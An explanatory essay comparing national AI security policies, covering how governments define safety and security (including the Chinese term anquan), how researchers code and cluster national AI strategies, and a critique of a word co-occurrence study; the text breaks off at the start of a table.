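# Comparing national AI security policies and judging whether their differences are dangerous

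## What "AI security" means and what to ask of a national policy

A national AI security policy is the set of laws, institutions and agreements through which a government tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) secure. Such policies have only recently become a subject of international politics. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the governments there asked for a regular scientific survey of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, and its risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second such survey. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated experts to advise on it.

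Governments can read much the same evidence about AI and still mean different things when they promise to make it secure. Anyone who compares their policies first has to work out what each government means by "security."

### Three meanings of AI security

The oldest meaning of "AI security" is the protection of AI systems from attack or theft. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) traces it to research on poisoned training data and on inputs that fool an image classifier, from a time when a model was a small component of a larger product. Models have since become valuable in themselves, and a thief would now want the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. AI security in this sense has failed if, for example, a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer to carry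 the weights out of a laboratory.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company spending its own money can defend itself against moderately skilled attackers within about a year, and against highly skilled ones within two or three. They estimate that defending against a state with a billion-dollar budget would take at least five years and the help of national security agencies, which is why private companies' security has become a concern for governments. Some of these researchers work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, so they have a stake in the answer.

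A second meaning is the protection of people and states from harm done with AI or by it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. The danger in this case is what a paying customer might do with the product, even if nobody breaks into a system or steals the model's weights.

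Governments also use the phrase to mean using AI for national defence. In this sense, a military cyber unit practises AI security when it uses a model to find holes in its own software before an enemy does. Gekker and colleagues include defensive cyber tools in their field but leave out most of AI's wider role in national strategy. American policy analysis can give that role its own category. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scheme for scoring AI policy proposals, treats AI as a defence tool and a geopolitical asset under "national security", and puts the protection of the public under a separate heading, "safety and security".

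A policy can serve one of these aims and do nothing for the others, and the aims sometimes conflict. A model that finds holes in a country's own software will also find them in its neighbour's, so a tool that one government uses for defence is a threat to the other.

### Security and safety

AI safety is the prevention of harm from AI systems, including accidents and loss of human control, whether or not anyone intends the harm. It overlaps heavily with protecting people from AI, and English-speaking engineers have worked hard to distinguish "safety" from "security".

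Researchers draw the line between AI safety and AI security in different places. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety stops a system from hurting its surroundings, and security stops malicious people from hurting or exploiting the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intention, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. The paper gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the text, will reveal accidental garbling, but an eavesdropper who alters the message can compute a new checksum. Guarding against her requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car that drives well but is open to hackers is safe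 but insecure, while a medical system that is well protected against intruders but gives bad advice because of biased training data is secure but unsafe.

Safety and security require different calculations. Engineers can estimate the risk of accidents from how often they happen, but Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that chance would trigger once in a million uses may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. A safety engineer therefore looks for the design with the lowest average harm across the circumstances that normally arise, while a security engineer looks for the design with the lowest maximum harm across everything an adversary might try. A product can do very well on the first measure and terribly on the second.

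If someone talks a chatbot into writing malicious software, researchers would disagree about whether that is a safety or a security problem. Bengio and colleagues would call it a safety problem, because they define safety as a low likelihood of harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Lin and colleagues would call it a security problem, because the user acted intentionally. Qi and colleagues would call getting past the model's guardrails a security failure and the damage that follows a safety failure. All three positions are reasonable, so two countries could outlaw the same act, one as a safety measure and the other as a security measure.

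Gekker and colleagues now list "AI security" among the terms whose meaning varies from one community to the next. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts universally agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, and that only "safety" is loosely defined. But usage already varied that month, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), assigned it to work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, which harm people rather than models.

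### One word for both

Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal by a computer scientist at Wuhan University, shows how broadly the word is used. *Anquan* appears in the Chinese term for functional safety, which concerns machines that fail, and in the Chinese titles of the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. The English phrase "safety-security co-assurance", a name for methods that check both properties together, becomes something like "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance" in Chinese.

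Zhao argues that Chinese engineers have to work out from context each time whether *anquan* means safety or security, and that documents lose the distinction. Zhao does not suggest that the engineers fail to see the difference. In a hypothetical example, reviewers are assessing the case that a self-driving car is safe, and an attacker could get round the check on software updates and change how the car perceives the road. If the file calls this an *anquan* problem, like everything else in it, the reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask who might attack the update system. Zhao gives no count of how often such mistakes happen. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using another existing word, *anbao* (安保), for security, while leaving the official names of laws and standards unchanged.

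Russian (*bezopasnost*), German (*Sicherheit*) and Spanish (*seguridad*) also use one word for both safety and security. The Center for AI Policy calls English one of the few languages that make the distinction. That may be fair for everyday vocabulary, but specialists can mark the difference in any language when they need to. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the P5 (2022), publish a joint glossary with a chapter on nuclear safety and security. Its Chinese title pairs *anquan* with *anbao*, the French uses *sûreté* and *sécurité*, and the Russian adds the word "physical" to mark security. The glossary has no legal force, and the working group, set up in 2011, did not produce a first edition until 2015. Gekker and colleagues list a shared glossary for AI among the things that still need to be built.

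Translators choose whether to render the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both, and their choice shapes what foreigners think a policy is about. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a white paper from a leading Chinese think tank gives the title as "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper", but the section on security implications begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's worries, which an English reader would consider safety topics. *Anquan* can also cover things that neither English word does. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard that lists 31 "main safety and security risks" (the original uses only *anquan*), with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top.

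Qi and colleagues worry that this could cause confusion in negotiations. American diplomats might propose an agreement on "AI safety" and intend it to include security. Their counterparts, used to nuclear talks that kept safety and security separate, could be surprised to find that the agreement covered both.

### Four more terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Capabilities keep rising, so a rule for frontier models covers different models from year to year unless legislators set a fixed threshold.

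An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can run or modify it. Such a model doesn't need to be stolen and can't be recalled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible because users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily. It treats managing misuse as an interest that countries share.

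An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Customs officers can stop a shipment of computer chips, but they can do very little about model weights that are already on the open internet.

Securitisation is a political process that need not change the technology itself. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026), which examines how American, European and Chinese policy texts apply the same words to different objects, takes the idea from Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when political actors succeed in presenting it as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. For example, a minister who starts calling chatbots a danger to the nation instead of a consumer product is attempting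 to securitise them.

### Five questions for any policy

Since the words are unreliable, a comparison does better to put the same questions to each country, in the same order:

1. What does the government want to protect?
2. From what, or from whom?
3. Who decides?
4. By what instrument, and is it binding or voluntary?
5. What does the government tell other countries, and what does it deny them?

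The first two questions are related, but answering one does not settle the other. A government that wants to protect its hospitals may be worried about foreign hackers, careless suppliers, or a model that nobody can control. It can learn something useful about careless suppliers from tests on ordinary cases, but much less about hackers. A security agency, a regulator, a court or the company itself may be the one to decide, and each tends to have different information.

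Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their own frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025. They find that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. A voluntary pledge can also become close to compulsory for companies that want a government's business, if that government buys only from companies that sign it.

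The last question is easy to forget because a domestic policy may not mention other countries, but nuclear history shows why it matters. Qi and colleagues note that when American officials considered sharing their methods abroad, safety techniques were often easier to share than security techniques, which could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. A government can therefore have a sensible reason to share safety knowledge freely while being more reluctant to share security knowledge.

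An invented case shows how much room the same promise leaves. Norvia and Calderra both sign a declaration in favour of "secure AI".

| Question | Norvia | Calderra |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | The weights of its two best models | People who rely on AI for medical advice |
| From what or whom | Foreign spies | Models that give dangerous answers, whoever makes them |
| Who decides | The prime minister's security adviser | An independent regulator, under the eye of the courts |
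| Instrument | Voluntary agreements with two companies | A binding law: no sale before a model passes its tests |
| What others learn | Allies hear of attempted thefts; no foreigner may inspect the models | The regulator publishes every result, flaws included |

A Norvian company then tries to sell its model in Calderra. The Calderran regulator insists on testing the model and publishing the results. Norvia's security adviser thinks this would show spies the model's weak points and asks the company to refuse. The regulator blocks the sale, even though both governments have kept their promise.

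Conflicts like this are the basis for a larger claim about real countries, that policies that each make sense at home may together leave gaps that no country covers and give governments reasons to distrust one another. On this view, if governments never reconcile their approaches, every country could become less secure over time, including those with good policies.

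## Measuring how alike national AI strategies are

Testing that claim first requires measuring how much the policies differ. Researchers who compare many countries at once mostly use national AI strategies, the documents in which governments explain what they want from AI and how they plan to get it. Canada published the first in 2017, and dozens of governments have followed. The strategies are public, cover similar ground, and are now numerous enough to compare quantitatively. But they are mainly civilian documents, which limits what researchers can learn from them about security.

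### Choosing the texts

A researcher comparing national AI strategies must first decide what counts as one. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories for documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country. By the end of 2025 they had found 95 national strategies, plus three regional ones from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector. One document they excluded was the AI strategy of Canada's defence department and armed forces. The rule is sensible, but it removes military AI strategies from the sample.

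Other counts differ. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) puts the number of countries with a strategy at "over 60". It can be hard to tell whether even a single country has one. *New Report* (2026), a survey of eight countries in the Middle East and North Africa by the nonprofit Digital Action, includes Tunisia because the government and the media had both referred to a Tunisian strategy. The researchers could not find the document. Faveri and Bhasin list Tunisia's strategy as still in progress.

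Faveri and Bhasin narrowed their sample further by dropping strategies that they could not obtain or that were not in English. They say the language rule excluded 11 texts, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages, including those of Argentina, Indonesia and Taiwan. Translation is an alternative. For a study of the Gulf monarchies, *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) hired professional translators for the Arabic documents and then had the results translated back as a check.

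Faveri and Bhasin's 74 national texts come from fewer than 74 countries because they counted each updated strategy as an additional text. A government that frequently updates its strategy therefore has more influence on the totals. Readers can at least see how these texts were counted, whereas *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) describes its sample as "15-20 national AI strategies", which is too vague for anyone to repeat the study.

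### Turning texts into numbers

The next step is coding, which means attaching labels to passages so that a researcher can count them. Faveri and Bhasin read all the strategies once to find recurring patterns, which they turned into a codebook, or list of labels. They sorted the labels into goals (what a policy is for), approaches (how the government will pursue it) and principles (what it must respect in doing so). Then they read everything again, copied each matching passage into a spreadsheet, and gave each strategy a 1 for every label that was present and a 0 for every label that was absent. Copying out the passages is laborious, but it lets someone else check each decision.

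Albous and colleagues instead fixed their codebook in advance. This makes it easier to notice what governments have left out, because a codebook drawn from the texts has no label for a subject that none of them raises. But the researchers' categories may fit the texts badly.

Coding strategies in ones and zeros also loses emphasis, so a sentence on human rights counts as much as a chapter. Software can recover some of it. Albous and colleagues weighted each word by how often it occurs in a document and how few of the other documents contain it. In a set of six strategies, their formula gives a word found in only one of them six times the weight of an equally frequent word found in all six. A topic model groups words that tend to occur together, so "patient", "hospital" and "diagnosis" might form one topic, and represents each strategy as a mixture of topics. *Unpacking the 'AI wardrobe'*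 describes a George Mason University project, funded by the US Defense Department, that used topic models on policies from more than seventy countries. The team pooled the results of many runs to make them more stable.

Language models can now do the coding, but they introduce their own problems. For MIT's *AI Governance Map*, a model classified about 1,000 governance documents, most of them American. The researchers found that it too often recorded a document as covering a subject when governance-related language was present. There is also no neutral way to choose a method. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports on an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed the same 63 United Nations texts in four ways and found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods.

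Many studies finish by clustering, which treats each country's scores as coordinates and groups the countries that lie close together. Most clustering methods produce groups even when the countries form a continuum, so finding four clusters doesn't prove that there are four kinds of AI policy.

### What governments agree on

Faveri and Bhasin found that 71 of the 74 texts support national AI research and 68 endorse the ethical use of AI. Building national capacity is a goal in 61 texts, and becoming an AI leader is a goal in 59. Far fewer have human rights (23) or national security (15) as a goal. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, fewer than 30 concentrate on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 35 mention human dignity or diversity and inclusion among their principles.

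Faveri and Bhasin call the low numbers divergence, which is a slightly odd reading of the figure for national security. Fifteen texts make national security a goal and 59 do not. Since 59 texts also make AI leadership a goal, the strategies are as alike in omitting national security as they are in including AI leadership. Human rights is a better example of divergence because the texts split more evenly, 23 to 51.

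Faveri and Bhasin take a useful idea from Howlett and Rayner's work on natural resource policy, "divergence within convergence", in which governments adopt the same general language but choose different means. Almost every government with a strategy promises ethical AI, but most of them do not propose consulting the public. Faveri and Bhasin worry that this amounts to "ethics washing", in which a government takes credit for a principle without doing much about it.

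Regional comparisons suggest that national strategies use similar general language partly because governments borrow it from regional texts. National strategies in Africa closely follow the African Union's on goals, approaches and principles. Faveri and Bhasin think that governments with little AI expertise of their own may be using the regional text as a template. EU members agree with the European Commission about the economy and skills, but they mention human rights and national security more often than the Commission does. Nordic-Baltic governments share ethical commitments with their regional strategy but have much less in common with it on goals and methods. Governments may well mean the sentences they borrow, but twenty governments using the same sentence is weaker evidence of agreement than if each had written its own.

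### Being alike and becoming alike

A count of 71 out of 74 shows that strategies are alike at one point in time. To tell whether they have become more alike, researchers need scores from at least two dates. One common test is whether the spread between countries has fallen. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

A researcher could score the strategies of Norvia, Calderra and two equally fictitious neighbours by giving each strategy two scores from 0 to 10, one for how firmly it promises secure AI and one for how far it relies on binding rules.

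| | Promise, 2019 | Promise, 2025 | Binding rules, 2019 | Binding rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvia | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Calderra | 8 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Tavia | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Osmark | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Mean | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

In 2019 the four scores for the promise lie 3, 3, 1 and 1 away from their mean. The squares of those distances average 5, so the spread is the square root of 5, or about 2.2. By 2025 it has shrunk to 0.7, so the governments have converged on the promise. Over the same six years the spread on binding rules has grown fivefold, which would make it harder for a company to sell one product in all four countries. Someone who studied only the promises would miss this and report a success for international cooperation.

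The spread can also fall when no government changes its policy. Suppose all four governments had kept their 2019 scores for the promise, and four other countries had then published their first strategies and scored 5 each. The standard deviation across the eight would be 1.6, down from 2.2. This can happen in real datasets because new countries keep joining. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter from the university's survey of AI, reports that emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024.

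Faveri and Bhasin explain the falling-spread test but instead chart how many strategies contain each code in each year. They conclude that convergence accelerated after 2020. Their data don't really support this, because the texts are spread unevenly across years, with 18 of the 74 from 2019 and only three from 2017. They acknowledge that raw totals can mislead, and that percentages would be no better when one year has only three texts. Their evidence that governments now say similar things about research and ethics is strong, but their evidence that convergence accelerated is much weaker.

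### Clusters that cut across the blocs

In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, May 2026), Antoine and Chalmers argue that the labels commentators often give national AI strategies don't describe the same kind of thing. These labels are innovation-led for the United States, regulation-led for Europe and state-led for China. Regulation is about how a country should govern AI, while innovation is about what AI should deliver, and a government can combine the two as it likes.

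One study scored the latest flagship AI strategy of each of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The strategies came from x.Machina, a policy database that the researchers founded. The scoring doesn't depend on keywords, so two governments can get similar scores even if they use different vocabulary. Clustering the scores gave four groups.

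| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Mexico |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Peru |
| Low-salience (little on any theme) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

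None of the three supposed models has a cluster to itself. EU members appear in all four clusters. China is grouped with India and Japan because all three governments give weight to the economy and the public sector without focusing strongly on ethics and regulation. The article doesn't report how well each country fits its cluster, so the more surprising groupings deserve some caution.

An older study, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, Brookings Institution, December 2023), had already found little sign of blocs. It rated 34 countries as high, medium or low on six attributes: data management, the treatment of algorithms, AI governance, capacity, industry and public services. The United States was high on all six and its neighbour Canada was low on all six. Only three pairs of countries had identical profiles: Belgium and Britain, France and Serbia,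 and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. The study also grouped China, India and Japan as countries mainly interested in the promise of AI, although it rated India high and China low on ethics, bias, transparency and trust in algorithms.

The study is now mostly of historical interest because it describes what governments had written by 2023, and many have rewritten their strategies since. Its ratings can also differ widely from a general impression of a country's policy. Denford and colleagues recalled finding in earlier work that China put very little effort into limiting AI's possible harms, but their ratings in this study placed China in the top group for AI governance, which covers security, regulation and risk.

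The George Mason team, by contrast, found familiar clusters of EU countries, East Asian states, and English-speaking and Commonwealth countries, plus one that joined Spain and Portugal to Latin America. Much of the difference in results probably comes from the methods. A topic model groups words that occur together, so it picks up borrowed phrasing, and the team noticed that some Latin American plans echoed the way Spain's plan organises its objectives. Antoine and Chalmers designed their scoring to look past vocabulary, so it could group Peru with Japan for its priorities even if Peru's plan were worded like Spain's.

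The choice of document matters at least as much. At first the George Mason team's model put the American, Japanese and Chinese strategies under the same main topic, one with many references to science and technology. When the team added papers from ministries and agencies, China separated from the other two, whose documents gave more prominence to consulting the public and outside groups. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States, and they say the shorter, narrower legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country somewhere else on the map. Canada's position may already be out of date, since *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* lists a new Canadian strategy from June 2026 whose aims include safeguarding democracy and building AI infrastructure under national control.

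### The missing defence policy

Antoine and Chalmers' eight themes don't include security or defence, so their clusters can't show which governments see AI as a weapon or which regard each other as threats. India and China, for example, are in the same cluster despite their border dispute.

Faveri and Bhasin look for security, but their categories are broad. Their codebook has a single goal for it, "Ensure National Security and Law and Order", which combines the work of armies and police, and it has no separate entry for defence. Another code, "Ensure Safety and Security", comes under human-centred AI. It could apply both to Norvia's promise to guard its model weights and to Calderra's promise to protect patients.

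Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments may deal with AI and national security outside their national AI strategies, and they point to Canada's 2026 *Defence Industrial Strategy*, which discusses AI throughout. The figure of 15 in 74 therefore does not show that most governments take little interest in the subject. Some official advice encourages governments to treat security separately. *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (Afina, 2024), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out how a government could prepare a strategy specifically for security and defence.

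Denford and colleagues found the same gap in 2023. No country in their sample named defence as an industry in which it planned to use AI, yet by their earlier estimate the US Department of Defense accounted for about 85 per cent of federal AI spending in 2022. Defence did appear in their results among the public services that the most ambitious governments wanted to improve, so whether a plan seemed to include the military depended partly on which list the reader checked.

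Two accurate descriptions of a country's AI policy can differ widely, as they do for Israel. Faveri and Bhasin cite Israel's 2024 strategy as an example of a government hoping that automation will improve public services and free workers for more valuable tasks. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the country's approach to AI as highly securitised and mentions its investments in military robotics and autonomous warfare.

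Studies of other documents give a different picture. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers laws and other governance documents, and national security is among the three sectors they cover most. CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024) compares security strategies that twelve countries published between 2017 and 2023, in which AI appears as a military resource or a threat. Both results are compatible with Faveri and Bhasin's, because a government can publish a civilian strategy about skills and hospitals in the same year as a defence review about drones.

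The large comparisons therefore provide fairly narrow evidence about security. They can show whether a government makes national security part of its public, civilian case for AI, and how common that is. They can't rank governments by how much they care about defence, and finding two governments in the same cluster doesn't suggest that they would warn each other about a dangerous model.

### Words and conduct

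Even a perfect reading of every strategy document would not show what governments do. *Unpacking the 'AI wardrobe'* notes that national plans often contain broad declarations that are meant as signals to other states or to voters and may not be achievable. The World Economic Forum counts more than 60 countries with a strategy, but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated money for computing capacity under national control. Digital Action found that governments across the Middle East and North Africa increasingly speak of ethical AI, while their safeguards are weak, voluntary or absent. A coder who gives each of those governments a 1 for ethics would describe the documents correctly but miss the lack of strong safeguards.

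Governments can also have strengths that they don't write about. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared 117 policy documents with countries' actual positions in the AI supply chain, which the report divides into 137 elements. They found that policies tend to name familiar end products, such as language models, and omit the materials, chip packaging and networking hardware behind them. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam's companies are linked to one position, while its territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. These differences affect what a government could withhold or lose in a crisis. Liu and Turobov add that the location of a company's headquarters or factory doesn't prove that the local government controls it.

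One way to improve a comparison of strategy texts is to also measure each country's capacity to carry out its strategy. The Arab Monetary Fund (2026) did this when it grouped Arab strategies into clusters and assessed each country's ability to implement them. This can reveal plans that a government lacks the means to fulfil, but it helps less when a government has the means and keeps its plans secret.

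## Finding out what each government means by safety and security

Coding whole strategies can show that two governments both promise "safe and secure AI", but not whether they mean the same thing by it. An official definition can settle what a government means, but policy documents often use "safety" without defining it. Researchers can then look at the words around "safety", which software can count across more text than anyone could read carefully. They can also look at how a government applies the word in practice, such as which test a company has to pass or which official can stop a sale. Learning this usually takes slow reading, preferably in the original language.

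The comparison of European, American and Chinese policy texts that Guo and Zhang published in January 2026 is a study of the first kind.

### Counting a word's neighbours

Guo and Zhang collected policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including laws such as the EU's AI Act, executive instruments such as President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and strategic statements such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their software treated each fixed expression, such as "conformity assessment", as one token, or unit of text. Because written Chinese has no spaces between words, they used a segmentation program and a list of more than 200 policy terms to decide where each word ended.

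The software then slid a 15-token window along the texts and counted two words as occurring together if they fell inside the same window. Guo and Zhang chose 15 tokens because that is roughly the length of a complicated clause in a policy document.

Raw counts would be misleading, because a common word such as "risk" turns up near almost everything. The useful question is whether two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Guo and Zhang measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

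NPMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ] ÷ [ −log₂ P(x, y) ]

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, P(y) is the share that contain y, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. The first part of the formula compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Dividing by the second part puts the result on a scale from −1 (the words never appear together) through 0 (they appear together as often as expected by chance) to 1 (they always appear together).

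Suppose a set of texts has 1,000 windows, of which 100 contain "safety", 50 contain "health" and 30 contain both. If the two words occurred independently, they would appear together in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the windows, or 5 windows. They appear together in 30, which is six times as many. The base-2 logarithm of 6 is 2.585, and −log₂ 0.03 is 5.059, so the NPMI is 2.585 ÷ 5.059, or about 0.51.

Guo and Zhang used these scores to draw a network of terms for each government. They dropped links with negative scores. But NPMI tends to give lower scores to very common words, so they used raw counts to keep some links to essential words such as "AI" and "safety". They then measured how central each term was. Degree centrality is the share of other terms that a term is linked to. Eigenvector centrality also takes account of how well connected those linked terms are.

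In the European network, "high risk" has the most links, while "conformity assessment" and "notified body" (the EU's name for an organisation that checks products before sale) have the highest eigenvector scores. In the American network, "risk" has the most links, and "education", "employment" and "finance" have the highest eigenvector scores. In the Chinese network, *anquan*, the word for both safety and security, has the most links, and terms for generated content and its labelling have the highest eigenvector scores.

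### Three neighbours and a large claim

In the European texts, the word most closely associated with "safety" is "health", with an NPMI of 0.517. In the American texts it is "robustness" (0.383), meaning a system's ability to keep working in difficult conditions. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely associated with *anquan* is *wending* (稳定), or "stability" (0.242).

Guo and Zhang infer that the EU governs AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as an engineering system that needs to perform well, and China as social infrastructure that must not disturb public order. They call this "structural incommensurability". Officials can read one another's documents and agree on general principles, but the same word leads to different procedures in each place, and no rule converts one government's measurements into another's. They think technical adjustments can't fix this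 because the governments aren't regulating the same thing.

If they are right, we can learn very little from an international declaration on "AI safety" about whether its signatories agree, and a safety certificate from one country would mean little in another. That is a lot to conclude from word counts, so we should check how well the counts support it.

### Checking the counts

Guo and Zhang publish the figures behind their scores.

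| | EU: "health" | US: "robustness" | China: "stability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI with "safety" or *anquan* | 0.517 | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| Windows containing the neighbour | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Of these, windows that also contain "safety" or *anquan* | 715 | 14 | 128 |
| Share | 73% | 93% | 95% |

The American result is the weakest. When a 15-token window moves along one token at a time, a single mention of a word falls inside 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows, so the finding that Americans associate safety with robustness seems to rest on one mention. "Reliability", the next-closest neighbour, also appears in 15.

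This is a known weakness of the method. *Two Roads Diverged* (2016), a study of how Twitter users write about the Chinese idea of *guanxi*, or personal connections, warns that the unnormalised version of the measure (PMI) gives rare words disproportionately high scores. Normalising reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example with 1,000 windows, a word that occurs in only one window, which also contains "safety", would score 0.33, while a word that occurs in 200 windows and shares 40 of them with "safety", twice as many as chance predicts, would score only 0.22.

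Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, notes that PMI uses only proportions and ignores the amount of evidence. Damani's alternative counts documents instead of words and requires stronger evidence for a high score. It matched human judgements about related words better than PMI on seven of eight datasets and tied on the other.

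In the American texts, "harm" is a better-supported neighbour of "safety". It appears in 657 windows, 147 of which also contain "safety", compared with about 91 expected by chance. Its NPMI is only 0.18, but that score is based on dozens of mentions. If the American government associates safety with preventing harm, it looks much more like the EU.

An official American definition supports the same conclusion. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, adopts an international definition under which a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. It covers robustness separately, under "valid and reliable". The word "robustness" appears repeatedly in NIST's text but apparently only once in Guo and Zhang's American corpus, so the corpus probably left this framework out.

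The Chinese score is low because *anquan* is so common. The published figures imply that it is in about 37 per cent of all the Chinese windows, so finding it near any given word is not very surprising. "Stability" is near *anquan* in 95 per cent of its windows but scores only 0.242, while in the European texts "health" is near "safety" in 73 per cent and scores 0.517. Even the Chinese term for "rights and interests", which never occurs without *anquan* nearby, scores only 0.225. NPMI can therefore rank neighbours within one set of texts, but it can't show that one government's association is stronger than another's.

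The meaning of "stability" in these texts is also unclear. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, use the word in two senses. Article 4 prohibits content that harms social stability, which fits Guo and Zhang's interpretation. Article 13 requires companies to provide a secure, stable and continuous service, meaning software that keeps working. This second sense is close to the reliability that Guo and Zhang consider typically American. A word count treats both as the same association. "Stability" appears in only 135 windows, or about nine mentions, so someone could read them all and sort them by meaning.

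Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that bridges technical and political subjects. In their appendix, it links to 14 of the 49 other terms, the same number as "safety" in both the European and the American networks. The appendix also gives its betweenness, the usual measure of whether a term forms a bridge between others, as 0.05, far below "R&D" (0.30) and "algorithm" (0.29). *Anquan* is a frequent word in Chinese policy, but these figures don't show that it is a main link between the other terms.

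The European result has the most evidence behind it, with 83 mentions of "health", but some of them come from a stock phrase. As the European Commission's *Article 1* page shows, the AI Act opens by promising "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights", and a July 2026 amending law from the Council of the European Union repeats the phrase. Each repetition raises the score without adding new information. The phrase does reflect a real choice by legislators to put AI under rules much like those for machinery and medical devices. Still, rerunning the calculation without it would be a good check, and Guo and Zhang don't report doing so.

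### Comparing different kinds of document

The three networks probably differ partly because they contain different kinds of text. A product law has to explain how companies prove compliance, so "conformity assessment" would be prominent in one from almost any country. An executive order gives tasks to departments, which encourages lists of sectors. "Finance" occurs only six times in the American texts but has the third-highest eigenvector score, possibly because it usually appears in a list with education and employment. A diplomatic initiative needs neither certificates nor lists of departments. It would be fairer to compare the AI Act with a binding Chinese regulation, and a Chinese diplomatic statement with an American one.

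The American corpus also seems small. The scores imply about 2,000 windows for the United States, compared with roughly 6,200 for China and 7,400 for the EU. Executive Order 14110 alone is much longer than 2,000 words, so the software probably discarded most words before counting. If so, a 15-token window could cover much more than the single clause it was meant to represent.

Part of that corpus is also out of date. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and official vocabulary has changed since. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 AI statement. Counting the words near "safety" finds nothing in such a document, even if the governments still worry about some of the same dangers under other names.

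More recent American policy gives some support to the robustness finding. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai quotes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But the analysis discusses that requirement in the context of national security missions, so it may be weak evidence of what Americans mean by safety in a hospital or a bank. Guo and Zhang's description of the United States may be right about some of its policy, but their word counts provide very little evidence for it.

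### Reading American and Chinese documents side by side

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found much more common ground through close reading. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents line by line in their original languages, labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method involved, and graded how far the two countries agreed. "Strong" overlap means that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" means some agreement but important differences, and "weak" means that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

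| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
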